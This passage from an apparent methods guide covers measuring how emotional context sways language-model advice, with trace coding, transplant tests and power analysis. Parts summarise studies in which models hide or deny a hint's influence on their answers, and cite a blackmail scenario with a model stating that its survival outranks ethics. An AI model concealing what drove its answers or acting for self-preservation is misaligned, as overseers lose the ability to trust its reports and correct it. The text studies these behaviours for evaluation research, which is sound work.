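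The first round of data had pointed to a different conclusion about two of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had spent its token allowance on reasoning, leaving replies with a median length of 46 characters, and GPT-5.5 had returned empty ones. Both looked unaffected by distress until Shin and colleagues changed the settings and collected the affected answers again. The scoring formula suggests how this could happen:

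score = (encouraging items + 16 − warning items) / 32 × 100

The encouraging items are encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone. The warning items are risk warnings, financial warnings, remarks that the grounds are insufficient, and advice to be cautious. Each item is scored from 0 to 4. An empty reply that scores 0 on all eight items gets a total of 50, whether the user was calm or distressed.

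#### Did the advice change, or only the sympathy?

The items for praise and supportive tone can supply 25 of the 100 points. A rise of 12.9 points equals about four rubric points, so an increase of two levels in both items would produce it. An answer with the strongest possible warnings, no encouragement or optimism, and full marks for praise and supportive tone would score 25, which is above the neutral average. No model's rise exceeded 25 points, so sympathy alone could in principle explain each rise, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 68.1 with distressed users, so at least 43 of its points came from the other six items.

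Shin and colleagues could easily check this with the existing scores by reporting the eight items separately and recalculating the effect without praise and supportive tone. Encouragement is also ambiguous, since a model can encourage a person without encouraging the plan. A new judge could score the stored answers only on whether they advise going ahead, and if that score also rises, it would show that the advice changed.

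#### Was it the emotion?

The neutral and distressed conversations have the same number of turns, but the distressed ones are probably longer because they add sentences about burnout and despair to the first three turns. The single-message condition doesn't rule out an effect of length, because it puts the same facts in one message and doesn't test the effect of adding words. Its 6.4-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.083), but it is half the size of the emotion effect and may be real.

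Counting the words in each condition would show how much the conditions differ in length. Reanalysis could do little to separate the effect of length from that of distress, because the two rise together in every scenario. A new condition could help separate them by using calm remarks about the user's commute or lunch that are as long as the distressed ones.

The models also wrote their own replies to the first three turns, so the effect reflects both the user's emotion and any sympathy in those replies. Prewritten replies would separate the two.

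A more basic objection is that the distress is partly evidence relevant to what the user should do. The would-be writer says they can only breathe when they write. Someone whose job is making them ill has a better reason to leave it than someone who is merely bored, even if they have the same savings. To address this, experimenters could ask career advisers how far the advice should differ between the two versions, or make the user distressed about something unrelated, such as a neighbour's noise.

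#### Can we trust the scores?

The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the six models under test. It saw only the replies, but some of them revealed the condition. For example, one Claude Opus reply described the user as "so exhausted". Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored all 324 conversations and found nearly the same effect, 13.9 points, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the judges. This is good evidence against favouritism by a Google judge, although Claude Sonnet was also under test and used the same rubric, which relies heavily on tone.

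In Shin and colleagues' study, two authors scored 72 items without knowing the model or condition. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with each other, and the average of their scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the judge's. They also scored about 24 points higher than the judge on average. If that gap is the same in every condition, it cancels out when conditions are compared. If it were 30 points for neutral conversations and 17 for distressed ones, correcting for it would remove the effect, and the reverse would double it. Shin and colleagues chose the sample for balanced coverage and didn't use it to estimate the effect of emotion. Reporting the gap for each condition would be a useful start. If the 72 items are evenly spread, there are 24 per condition, which is above Arawjo's minimum but would leave each gap very uncertain.

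#### Three scenarios

Endorsement rose with distress in all three scenarios. If emotion were equally likely to raise or lower scores in each scenario, all three would still rise one time in eight. Repeating the same conversations can't reduce that chance, because the study would still include only three risky decisions. The three decisions are also alike, since in each the user wants to quit a job based on little evidence.

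Another 20 or 30 scenarios would show how general the effect is, especially if some of the users were determined *not* to act. For example, a distressed user might insist on staying in a failing business and ask the model to agree. If the models also endorse staying more often, they are giving in to distressed people. If they endorse it less often, distress may be making them favour change.

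## Measuring changes in the reasoning

Suppose that after the text about the bad concert, the model's bakery advice is more cautious and its reasoning traces contain more about lost invoices. A researcher might report that gloomy text made the model think about risks, which made it cautious. That conclusion contains three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
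| The passage changed the advice | Scores differ between conditions by more than rewording explains |
| The passage changed the written reasoning | Coded traces differ between conditions by more than rewording explains |
| The written reasoning carried the effect to the advice | The advice changes when the researcher swaps the trace and leaves the passage alone |

Evidence for the first two claims doesn't establish the third. The bad concert could have changed both the trace and the advice without the trace affecting the advice. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that a trace doesn't necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first.

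### Coding a trace

Here is an invented trace from the bad-concert condition, with its sentences numbered.

> (1) The owner is asking whether to replace the software. (2) Switching could lose invoices. (3) The concert shows that new equipment can fail on the night. (4) Still, the staff waste five hours a week now. (5) I'd probably advise waiting. (6) The program is affordable at $2,000. (7) But lost invoices are worse than lost hours, so they should wait and test it first.

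| Feature | Rule | Code for this trace |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations | Use the rubric's lists of risks and benefits, and add affordability | Lost records, saved time, affordability |
| Order | Note whether a risk or a benefit comes first | Risk |
| Weight | 0 = absent; 1 = raised; 2 = given as a reason for the advice. Name one main reason. | Lost records 2 (main), saved time 1, affordability 1 |
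| Mention of the passage | Absent, mentioned only, dismissed, or used as an argument | Used as an argument |
| First conclusion | Position of the first recommendation | Sentence 5 of 7 |

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used a similar scheme to study how short cues change moral choices. A judge model gave each of 17 possible reasons one of three levels, like the weights above, and picked the main reason. It also coded whether the trace went along with the cue, rejected it, claimed to ignore it, mentioned it without settling the matter, or left it out. A general remark about what people prefer didn't count as a mention of the cue. By the same rule, "new equipment can fail" shouldn't count as a mention of the concert unless the trace refers to the concert.

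Their judge was told which option the model had chosen, so it could have read the trace as leading up to that choice. In the bakery example, the coder that labels considerations should see neither the advice nor the passage. Only the coder that labels mentions needs to see the passage. The usual checks on a judge apply to both coders.

Coded weight describes how prominent a reason is in the text, but a prominent reason may have very little effect on the outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. They deleted one sentence of a trace at a time, had the model rewrite everything from that point 100 times, and measured how the outcomes changed. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect, while sentences in which the model planned the blackmail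 had a larger one.

A change in the length of a reasoning trace is easier to interpret if you know where the first conclusion appears. When Rodionov and colleagues put Shakespeare before mathematics problems, one model reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner, but the part of the trace after that answer shrank by 36%, so the model had mostly cut its checking. But a model may settle on an answer before writing it down. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests for this by cutting the trace after each sentence and asking for an answer straight away. If the bakery advice is already the same after sentence 2 as after sentence 7, the later sentences probably didn't determine it.

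All this requires the full trace, and some providers show only a summary. A summary can drop a passing mention of the concert or reorder the arguments, so it can't support claims about order, weight or the first conclusion. Blandfort and colleagues' analysis included GPT-5.2, which is closed, so the "traces" they coded for it were probably summaries. Open models are safer for this part of the study.

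### Cues that push both ways

Blandfort and colleagues ran each choice with no cue, with a cue towards option A, and with the same cue towards option B. They used three sets of questions. In the first, a triage task, the model chose which of two groups of one to ten people to save from death. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality. The other two sets were BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral problems. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning.

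One of the seven kinds of cue was an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy if you favored" one group). Others cited a survey, the user's own preference or something the user had vaguely heard. Another gave three examples in which the smaller group was saved.

| | Triage | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in choices (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average drift when the no-cue condition was repeated | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
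| Share of significant effects that ran against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The second row shows their measure of noise, which is how far the results moved when they collected the no-cue answers again with the same settings. The cues moved choices 5 to 14 times as far, although the repeats covered only models without reasoning.

To check for an effect of wording, one experiment also included irrelevant sentences with the same grammar, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz. In most models, the real cues had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant ones. But Llama without reasoning responded more strongly to the jazz survey than to the real one.

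Effects that ran against the cue, or *backfires*, came disproportionately from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. They made up about three-quarters of its significant effects on triage and BBQ. With no cue, GPT-5.2 saved the young group 57.2% of the time. This rose to 89.6% when the user preferred the young, but it also rose to 69.9% when the user preferred the old. In the terms used for the concerts, the direction effect is about 20 points and the common shift is about 23. Someone who tested only the second cue would have concluded that the model does the opposite of what users want. The backfire persisted across ten rewordings of the cue.

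These shifts are a poor guide to how a concert story might affect the model, because every cue points to one of the options and the story does not.

### Self-reported and measured influence

Blandfort and colleagues then asked two of the models, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had affected their choice. In 78% of 5,200 trials from conditions with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had an effect. In one example, GPT-5.2 quoted the remark about saving elderly people and said it had picked the other group because it was larger, three people against two.

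GPT-5.2 supplied 5,100 of those trials, so the 78% mostly reflects that model. DeepSeek supplied the other 100 and reported an influence in 92% of them. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 reported an influence in 79% of trials where the cue had the intended effect, but in only 25% of trials where it had the opposite effect.

The 78% is not the share of denials that were false. Blandfort and colleagues identified backfires by comparing whole conditions, so they can't tell what the model would have chosen without the cue in any single trial. Suppose a cue raises the share of answers choosing the larger group from 60% to 80% (invented figures). If the cue moved answers in only one direction, it changed about 20 of every 100, and a denial would be correct for the other 80.

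A model's self-report can't replace the comparison between conditions. Influence is the difference between what the model did and what it would have done after another passage, and the model has been given only one passage. If its self-report is that the bad concert played no part in its advice, that report can't be based on a comparison with its advice after the good concert.

A better test of honesty uses answers that almost never vary. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. More than 99% of the lists included an expected name, such as Einstein. When the researchers inserted a reason to omit that name into the model's trace, the share of lists that included it fell to between 7% and 44%. Nearly every omission must therefore have come from the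 inserted text. The researchers then asked why the name was missing. The models' answers gave the inserted reason in about 8% of cases when it was extreme ("I HATE HUMAN") and 40% when it was plausible. These rates may be slightly low, because the researchers seem to have asked this even when the name was still on the list.

Asking a model how a passage made it feel also has problems. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), models rated how winning or losing money would feel. Ratings collected one at a time rose steeply for small sums and then levelled off, while ratings collected together were almost proportional to the money. The ratings didn't reliably explain the models' gambles better than the sums did.

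Self-report can still show whether a model in the bakery study noticed the concert, since GPT-5.2 almost always identified the cue correctly.

### Whether traces mention what moved the answer

Researchers have mostly tested traces by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a hint could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study of two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to more model families and finds that models acknowledge social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules. It also finds that models often acknowledge a hint in the trace and then leave it out of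 the answer, so a researcher who looks for mentions of the concert only in the final advice could miss many of them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because a trace leaves out most of what happened inside the model. They reproduced the usual result, in which at least 80% of the traces for changed answers didn't mention the hint, and then collected more traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts.

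That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach it in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference. Their more relevant finding here is that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the trace even when the trace didn't mention the hint. A gloomy passage could work the same way, by making the model consider lost invoices first even if the trace never mentioned the concert.

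### Emotion and longer reasoning

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with up to about 4 billion parameters on games of cooperation, trust and bidding. They induced emotions by *steering*, or adding to the model's internal activity a pattern taken from people's descriptions of emotional events. They measured how far each choice moved from the unsteered one, as a share of the possible range. In 18 of the 23 models, choices moved further when the model reasoned step by step. For Qwen3-4B, the average shift rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

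The paper concludes that reasoning can amplify emotional disturbances, but its control condition weakens the claim that the effect is specific to emotion. With step-by-step reasoning, random patterns moved choices slightly more than emotional ones in all 23 models. Reasoning also increased the effect of random patterns in 19 of them. A second measure counted only movement in the direction that research on people predicts. Emotional patterns produced more of this movement than random ones in many models, but reasoning increased it in only nine of the 23. Reasoning seems to have made these small models easier to disturb in general.

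In Qwen3's reasoning mode, longer traces went with larger changes in choice and with more emotional words. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias builds up as the model reasons. The correlation can't show that the emotional words changed the choices, for at least three reasons:

- A longer trace has room for more words of every kind.
- Difficult decisions may produce both long traces and unstable choices.
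- The steering acted on every token, so it could have produced the words and the choice separately, and a longer trace gave it more time to act.

In Blandfort and colleagues' triage task, by contrast, reasoning reduced the effect of social-pressure cues, including the emotional appeal, by 65% on average. On BBQ the reduction was slight. But reasoning more than tripled the effect of the three examples on both tasks, apparently because models treated them as clues to a hidden rule. Reasoning also reduces the effect of gain-loss wording. Tak and colleagues, however, found that it made choices both more rational and more sensitive to induced emotion.

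One explanation is that a model can recognise a plea in the prompt and argue against it, but can't do the same with a change to its internal activity. When the prompt tells a model to act frightened, reasoning helps it do so. The concert passage is visible text with no plea or instruction, so we can't use these results to predict how reasoning would change its effect.

Testing the bakery question with and without reasoning would help, but *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that flagship models no longer let users turn reasoning off. Asking for only the answer isn't enough either. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them the model was still free to reason in writing. The researcher has to write the start of the model's answer and cut the answer off after a few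 words, which works better for a one-word choice than for a page of advice.

### The transplant test

To find out whether the trace carried the effect, the researcher can move traces from one condition to another.

1. Collect traces after the neutral and the bad concert, and choose among them at random.
2. Cut each one just before its first recommendation, because the model might otherwise copy the conclusion.
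3. Delete sentences about the concert, which would make no sense after a different passage.
4. Insert each trace into both prompts as the start of the model's reasoning, let the model finish, and score the advice.

| Passage in the prompt | Trace from the neutral condition | Trace from the bad-concert condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral concert | 58 | 53 |
| Bad concert | 55 | 50 |

In these invented results, the total effect is 50 − 58 = −8 points. Putting the bad-concert traces after the neutral passage lowers the score by 5 points, so that much can pass through the written reasoning. Putting the neutral traces after the bad-concert passage lowers it by 3, which must come from the passage by some other route. These two effects add up to the total. If the bottom-right score were 46, the total would be −12, but the two effects would still add up to only −8. The passage and the trace would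 then reinforce each other, and no single percentage could describe the trace's share.

The top-left cell is a control. Its traces are also transplanted, so cutting and inserting traces can't explain the 5-point drop. If its average differs much from the average for untouched neutral answers, the procedure is changing the advice.

Macar and colleagues ran this kind of test on a DeepSeek model. They gave it exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and, for each of 40 questions, chose one trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the trace to a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and had the model finish it 100 times at each point. The share of hinted answers rose gradually along the trace, with no single decisive sentence. However, because they had picked traces that ended in the hinted answer, those traces would push the model towards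 it regardless of what had produced them. The bakery study should therefore choose its traces at random.

Rodionov and colleagues' data show that a prompt can affect when a model stops reasoning even if the reasoning so far is the same. They removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and let the model continue the same text under different prompts. The model finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time with a long extract from Shakespeare in the prompt, and 21% of the time without it.

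#### What the test assumes

The model must treat the inserted trace as its own reasoning. In a small comparison, Hao and colleagues found that it did so only when the text was in the reasoning section. When they put the same text in the user's message, the model treated it as a request from the user. Putting the text in the reasoning section may not be enough, though. Macar and colleagues inserted single sentences that the model would have been unlikely to write at that point, and these had small, unstable effects even when the same model had written them elsewhere. A whole opening is more coherent than one stray sentence, but the researcher should still check that the bad-concert traces aren't much less probable after the neutral passage than the neutral traces are. If they are, the model may disregard them, and the test will underestimate how much of the passage's effect comes through the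 reasoning.

Deleting the sentences about the concert can also lower the estimate if those sentences influenced the advice. The result also depends on where the trace is cut. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes cuts at one third, two thirds and just before the answer. Cuts at these points would show where in the trace the bakery advice begins to change.

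### Measuring valence inside the model

A transplant moves only the words of a trace, but when a model writes a trace after a passage about a bad concert, it also stores the results of internal calculations for each word, and these may carry some of the passage's tone. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested this possibility by having models describe two imaginary "zones" with meaningless names. They kept the text identical in every condition and steered the model towards a positive or negative state only while it processed the text about one zone. After they turned the steering off, five of seven open models tended to choose that zone if the steering had been positive and avoid it if the steering had been negative. In a transplant test, an influence like this would count towards the 3 points that bypass the trace, even if the model's reasoning had carried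 it.

With an open model, a researcher can measure how positive or negative the model's internal state is when the bakery question begins, and again as the model writes its advice. This would show whether the concert's tone affects the internal state and how long the effect lasts. To show that the internal state affects the advice, the researcher must steer that state directly, using random patterns as a control. This steering may change the state far more than a 150-word story does.

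The tone may also stay attached to the concert and not affect how the model reasons about an unrelated bakery. When Berg and Kaiser's text described another person visiting the zone, steering changed the model's own choice about as much as when the model was the visitor. The valence seemed to belong mainly to the place rather than to a mood of the model's.

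## Deciding sample sizes and analysing the results

A researcher can easily collect 1,000 answers to the bakery question after the good concert and another 1,000 after the bad one. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

√(15²/1,000 + 15²/1,000) ≈ 0.67 points

That precision applies only to this pair of passages and this question. With the flower show, or a question about a hairdresser's booking system, the difference might be ten points higher or lower.

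### Four sources of variation

Suppose a study has P passage pairs and Q questions, asks every question after every passage, and collects R answers each time. Then

variance of the average direction effect = pair variance/P + question variance/Q + interaction variance/(PQ) + 2 × answer variance/(PQR)

The standard error is the square root of this total. Answer variance counts twice because the direction effect subtracts one average from another.

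| Term | What varies | Standard deviation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair variance | The direction effect, from one passage pair to another | 6 |
| Question variance | The direction effect, from one question to another | 8 |
| Interaction variance | The extra effect of a particular pair on a particular question, such as a broken sound system on advice about software | 10 |
| Answer variance | The score, from one answer to another after the same prompt | 15 |

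Each variance is the square of its standard deviation. With one pair, one question and 1,000 answers per passage, the total is 36 + 64 + 100 + 0.45, so the standard error is about 14 points. The last term alone would give 0.67. If tone had no effect on average across all pairs and questions, a researcher who used 0.67 as the standard error would still find a "significant" effect about 93% of the time.

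The designs in the next table all use 3,000 answers per condition.

| Pairs | Questions | Answers per question and passage | Standard error | Effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 6.28 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 3.75 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 6 | 2.29 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 1.64 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 100 | 1 | 1.42 | 4.0 |

In the three-pair design, differences between pairs account for 12 of the 14.1 units of variance, and random variation between answers accounts for only 0.15. Even an unlimited number of answers would lower the standard error only from 3.75 to 3.73. Going from 3 pairs to 30 cuts the standard error by more than half, with no extra answers. Pairs and questions then contribute about equally to the variance, so it makes sense to add more of both.

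The last column is the standard error times 2.8, which is the sum of 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. This multiplier assumes that the researcher already knows the variances. With three pairs, the researcher must estimate the pair variance from three numbers, which raises the multiplier to about 5 and the smallest effect they could reliably detect from 10.5 points to about 19. The correction is negligible with 30 pairs, but a single pair isn't enough to estimate the pair variance at all.

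### How many passages are enough?

Psychologists have often made the same mistake in studies of people. They treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but don't do the same for the words, faces or stories they show them. Clark warned language researchers about this in 1973. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, think it probably explains many failed replications. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the mistake made false positives at least ten times as common as intended in extreme cases.

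In 2014 Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that power usually approaches a ceiling as the number of participants grows, and that the ceiling can be low if there are few stimuli. Collecting repeated answers from a model raises power only up to the same kind of ceiling. If the true direction effect is 5 points, the three-pair design would detect it at most 27% of the time, however many answers the researcher collected, while the design with 30 pairs and 50 questions would detect it about 86% of the time.

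Recommendations for the number of stimuli differ widely. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that detecting small effects may require more than 100. That many stimuli can tire human participants, but fatigue isn't a problem for a model if each trial starts in a new conversation, so the main work is writing and checking the passages.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations. On this view, researchers should choose stimuli mainly to ensure that an effect has the cause they think it has, and look at the result for each stimulus instead of relying on the average. One example is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if it was intentional. Averaged over 20 pairs of stories, the two versions scored 2.55 and 3.20, a clear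 difference, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. In the pair with the largest effect, a man cut himself either on purpose, to deal with emotional pain, or by accident while chopping vegetables. Readers may have wanted to reveal the first secret to get him help, not to punish a misdeed.

An average near zero can be just as misleading. In another study that Simonsohn reanalysed, students chose Black partners for a task 23% of the time in one kind of pose and 22% in another. The original paper concluded that pose made no difference, but its effect was significant for about half of the individual partners. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an open one.

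A *stimulus plot* shows the effect for each pair in order of size, next to the spread that chance would produce if every pair had the same true effect. Some spread is inevitable, just as five people who each toss 20 coins won't all get ten heads. In the invented bakery study, real differences between pairs would add to this spread. With an average effect of 5 points and a standard deviation of 6 points across pairs, about one pair in five would shift the advice in the opposite direction.

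The variance formula explains much of the disagreement over sample sizes. If the pair standard deviation were 1 point instead of 6, three pairs would give a standard error of 1.56, slightly smaller than 30 pairs give in the original example. A few passages are enough when all of them have nearly the same effect, but researchers can't know in advance whether they do, and they need more than a few passages to find out.

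The formula also covers only random differences between pairs. If the bad version is more agitated than the good one in every pair, adding pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the effect of agitation. Ten pairs that pass every check are therefore better than 30 that share a flaw. However, Wells and Windschitl emphasise in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that too few stimuli can threaten the interpretation of an effect as well as its generality. For a claim about tone in general, about 30 carefully checked pairs is a reasonable target.

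The choice of topics should also follow a rule that someone else could repeat. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis propose "Mix-and-Match", which divides possible stimuli into categories and samples from each. For the bakery study, the categories could combine a kind of event (a performance, a journey, a family occasion) with a cause of success or failure (weather, equipment, other people). A replication should draw new passages from the same categories. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends new stimuli, and often more of them, so that peculiarities of the first set can't produce the same result twice.

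### What clustering costs

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used real model answers to measure how much scores vary when problems come from too few sources. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small Qwen model answered sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the average score across sets was 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when the problems came from only ten templates, with ten variants of each.

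The reason is that a model that solves one variant usually solves the others. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, was about 0.74, so roughly three-quarters of the variation in success lay between templates. The *design effect* turns this into a loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 10 problems per template, the design effect is 7.66, so 100 problems from ten templates give only about as much information as 13 problems from separate templates. Increasing the number of variants from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

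By this formula, the standard deviation should have grown by a factor of √7.66, or about 2.8, but it grew by about 3.5. The benchmark has only 250 templates, and the spread-out sets used 100 of them without repeats, so their averages varied less than the formula assumes. When Qiu adjusted for the limited number of templates, predictions from a pilot came within a few percent of the typical result. A study of concerts and coach trips doesn't need this adjustment, because writers can always invent more stories. But a company that tests 30 of its 40 standard notices, and only wants to know about those 40, can multiply the pair variance by 1 − 30/40, or a quarter.

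Even a small intraclass correlation can make estimates noticeably less precise when the groups are large. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, differences between code repositories accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Yet taking 40 tasks from two repositories, instead of choosing them at random from all 12, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

In the bakery study, what matters is the clustering of the *effects*, since differences in the scores themselves mostly cancel when the researcher subtracts one condition from the other. The three-pair design gives 150 differences, one for each combination of pair and question. Each has a variance of 36 + 64 + 100 + 2 × 225/20 = 222.5, of which pairs account for 16% and questions for 29%. Every pair appears in 50 differences and every question in three, so

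design effect = 1 + 49 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.29 ≈ 9.5

The 150 differences are worth about 16 independent ones, even though they come from 6,000 answers.

### A null result from 28,000 trials

In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues tested positive and negative prompts on a scale few earlier studies had matched. Two theories made opposite predictions: praise should lower accuracy if flattery makes models too eager to please, whereas threats should lower it if pressure impairs their performance. The researchers specified four hypotheses in advance and tested five 2026 frontier models on questions from four reasoning benchmarks, with the emotional prompts at three levels of intensity. They ran 12,000 positive trials, 12,000 negative and 4,000 neutral.

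The difference between positive and negative prompts was +0.04 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.42. The studies behind the two theories reported differences of 2 to 5 points on comparable tasks. The result also casts doubt on the original *EmotionPrompt* work, which reported gains of 8% to 115% from emotional prompts but used only 13 to 20 items, compared with 200 to 1,319 per cell in the study by Joshi and colleagues.

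The interval is narrow partly because every condition used the same items. About half of the variation in results came from differences between items (an intraclass correlation of 0.51), and comparing each item with itself across conditions removes it. If the 24,000 emotional trials had been independent, the interval would have been about ±0.8 points instead of ±0.38.

The comparison with neutral prompts is less settled. Accuracy was 88.9% with neutral prompts and 1.3 to 1.4 points lower with either tone. In the terms used for the concerts, the direction effect was almost zero, but there may have been a negative common shift. The p-values were about 0.02 before correction for the number of tests and about 0.06 after. The uncorrected values are close to what an unpaired test would give when comparing 12,000 trials with 4,000 neutral ones. If that is how Joshi and colleagues calculated them,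 pairing the items could give a clearer answer from the same data. More neutral trials would also have helped.

Joshi and colleagues added a control with an unemotional distraction. It supported the idea that irrelevant text of any kind slightly lowers accuracy, which fits the results with Shakespeare and other unrelated openings. They call the control exploratory because they chose it after seeing the main result, so this idea is better treated as a hypothesis for the next study than as an explanation of this one.

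The main null result is strong evidence about average accuracy. However, the mixed model, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, allows items and language models to differ in accuracy but not in how they respond to tone. If praise hurt one language model and threats hurt another, the two effects could cancel in the average. The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of emotional phrases. All the questions had right answers, so the result may not apply to requests for advice.

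### Paired differences and the mixed model

The bakery analysis should start with the same kind of pairing, calculating a direction effect for each combination of passage pair and question. Thirty pairs and 50 questions give 1,500 differences, and their average is the overall direction effect. To estimate the common shift, the analysis should use a separate set of differences measured from the neutral passage.

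If the differences sit in a grid with one row per pair and one column per question, a spreadsheet can estimate the standard error:

standard error² ≈ (variance of row averages)/P + (variance of column averages)/Q − (leftover variance)/(PQ)

The leftover variance is what remains after removing the row and column averages. The first two terms both include it, so the third subtracts it once.

A *mixed model* does the same job and can also handle unequal numbers of answers or adjust for differences in arousal within the tolerance. It is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, such as the direction effect, with random effects, which describe how a sample of pairs or questions varies. In the statistical language R, with the lme4 package, the model is:

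`lmer(score ~ c + (c | pair) + (c | question) + (c | pair:question))`

c is +½ after a positive passage and −½ after a negative one, so its coefficient is the direction effect in points. The bracketed terms let each pair, each question and each combination of the two have its own average score and direction effect. The model can estimate all four variances in the formula only with at least two answers for each question and passage. With one answer, it can't separate the interaction from random variation between answers, which is a good reason to collect two. Judd and colleagues warn that coding the conditions as 0 and 1 would change the meaning of the variances.

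A common error is to write `(1 | pair)` instead of `(c | pair)`. The first form has only *random intercepts*, so average scores can differ between pairs but the effect of tone is the same in all of them. The second adds *random slopes*, which let the effect vary. In the invented three-pair study, a model with only random intercepts for pairs and questions would give a standard error of about 0.43 points instead of 3.75. The example code in Lin's workflow also has only random intercepts, but a note recommends adding slopes when the condition varies within items, as it does here.

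#### Intervals with few passages

A confidence interval computed from three pairs may be far too narrow. Lin advises against relying on ordinary cluster-robust standard errors, a simpler way to allow for grouped data, when there are fewer than roughly 20 groups. Corrected versions, such as CR2, are useful for checking whether a conclusion depends on the method.

Another popular method, the *cluster bootstrap*, repeatedly draws whole groups from the data and recalculates the result. It can't capture variation that is missing from those groups, so its intervals can be too narrow when there are few of them. Qiu found that with ten templates, its 95% intervals included the true score 85% of the time, compared with 51% for intervals that ignored the templates. With tasks from two repositories, the bootstrap intervals included the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository, they never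 did. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from other data raised this to at least 93% in all of these cases.

A *sign-flip test* shows how little three pairs can establish. If tone has no effect, the average difference for each pair is as likely to be positive as negative, so the researcher can list every combination of signs and count how many give a result at least as extreme as the observed one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a free Python library that runs this test exactly for up to 12 differences. Three pairs have eight combinations, so even if all three differences point the same way, the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/8, or 0.25. At least six pairs are needed for a value below 0.05 (2/64, or about 0.03).

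#### Results for each model

The researcher should analyse each language model separately and report every result. Readers can easily mistake an average over five models for a finding about language models in general, and the average can hide effects in opposite directions. With fewer than five independent models, Lin recommends treating differences between them as descriptive. Estimating how much models vary in general takes about 20 models, and many models are related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

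Effects should be reported in points on the original scale. Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation, but this makes a trivial effect look large for some models, which give nearly the same answer every time. A 2-point effect is 0.13 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 15 points, and a full standard deviation if it is 2 points.

### Many tests

A study with five models, three contrasts and four outcomes involves 60 tests. If context has no effect on any outcome, about three tests will still be significant at the 5% level. Researchers who try different prompts, settings and scoring rules add many more tests, often without counting them.

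Lin suggests choosing one or a few primary tests in advance and applying the *Holm correction* to them. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. For example, three primary tests with p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20 have adjusted values of 0.036, 0.06 and 0.20, so only the first remains significant.

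For a fixed list of secondary tests, a less strict option is to control the *false discovery rate* (the expected share of false positives among the significant results). For open-ended exploration, Lin recommends reporting estimates and intervals without claiming significance.

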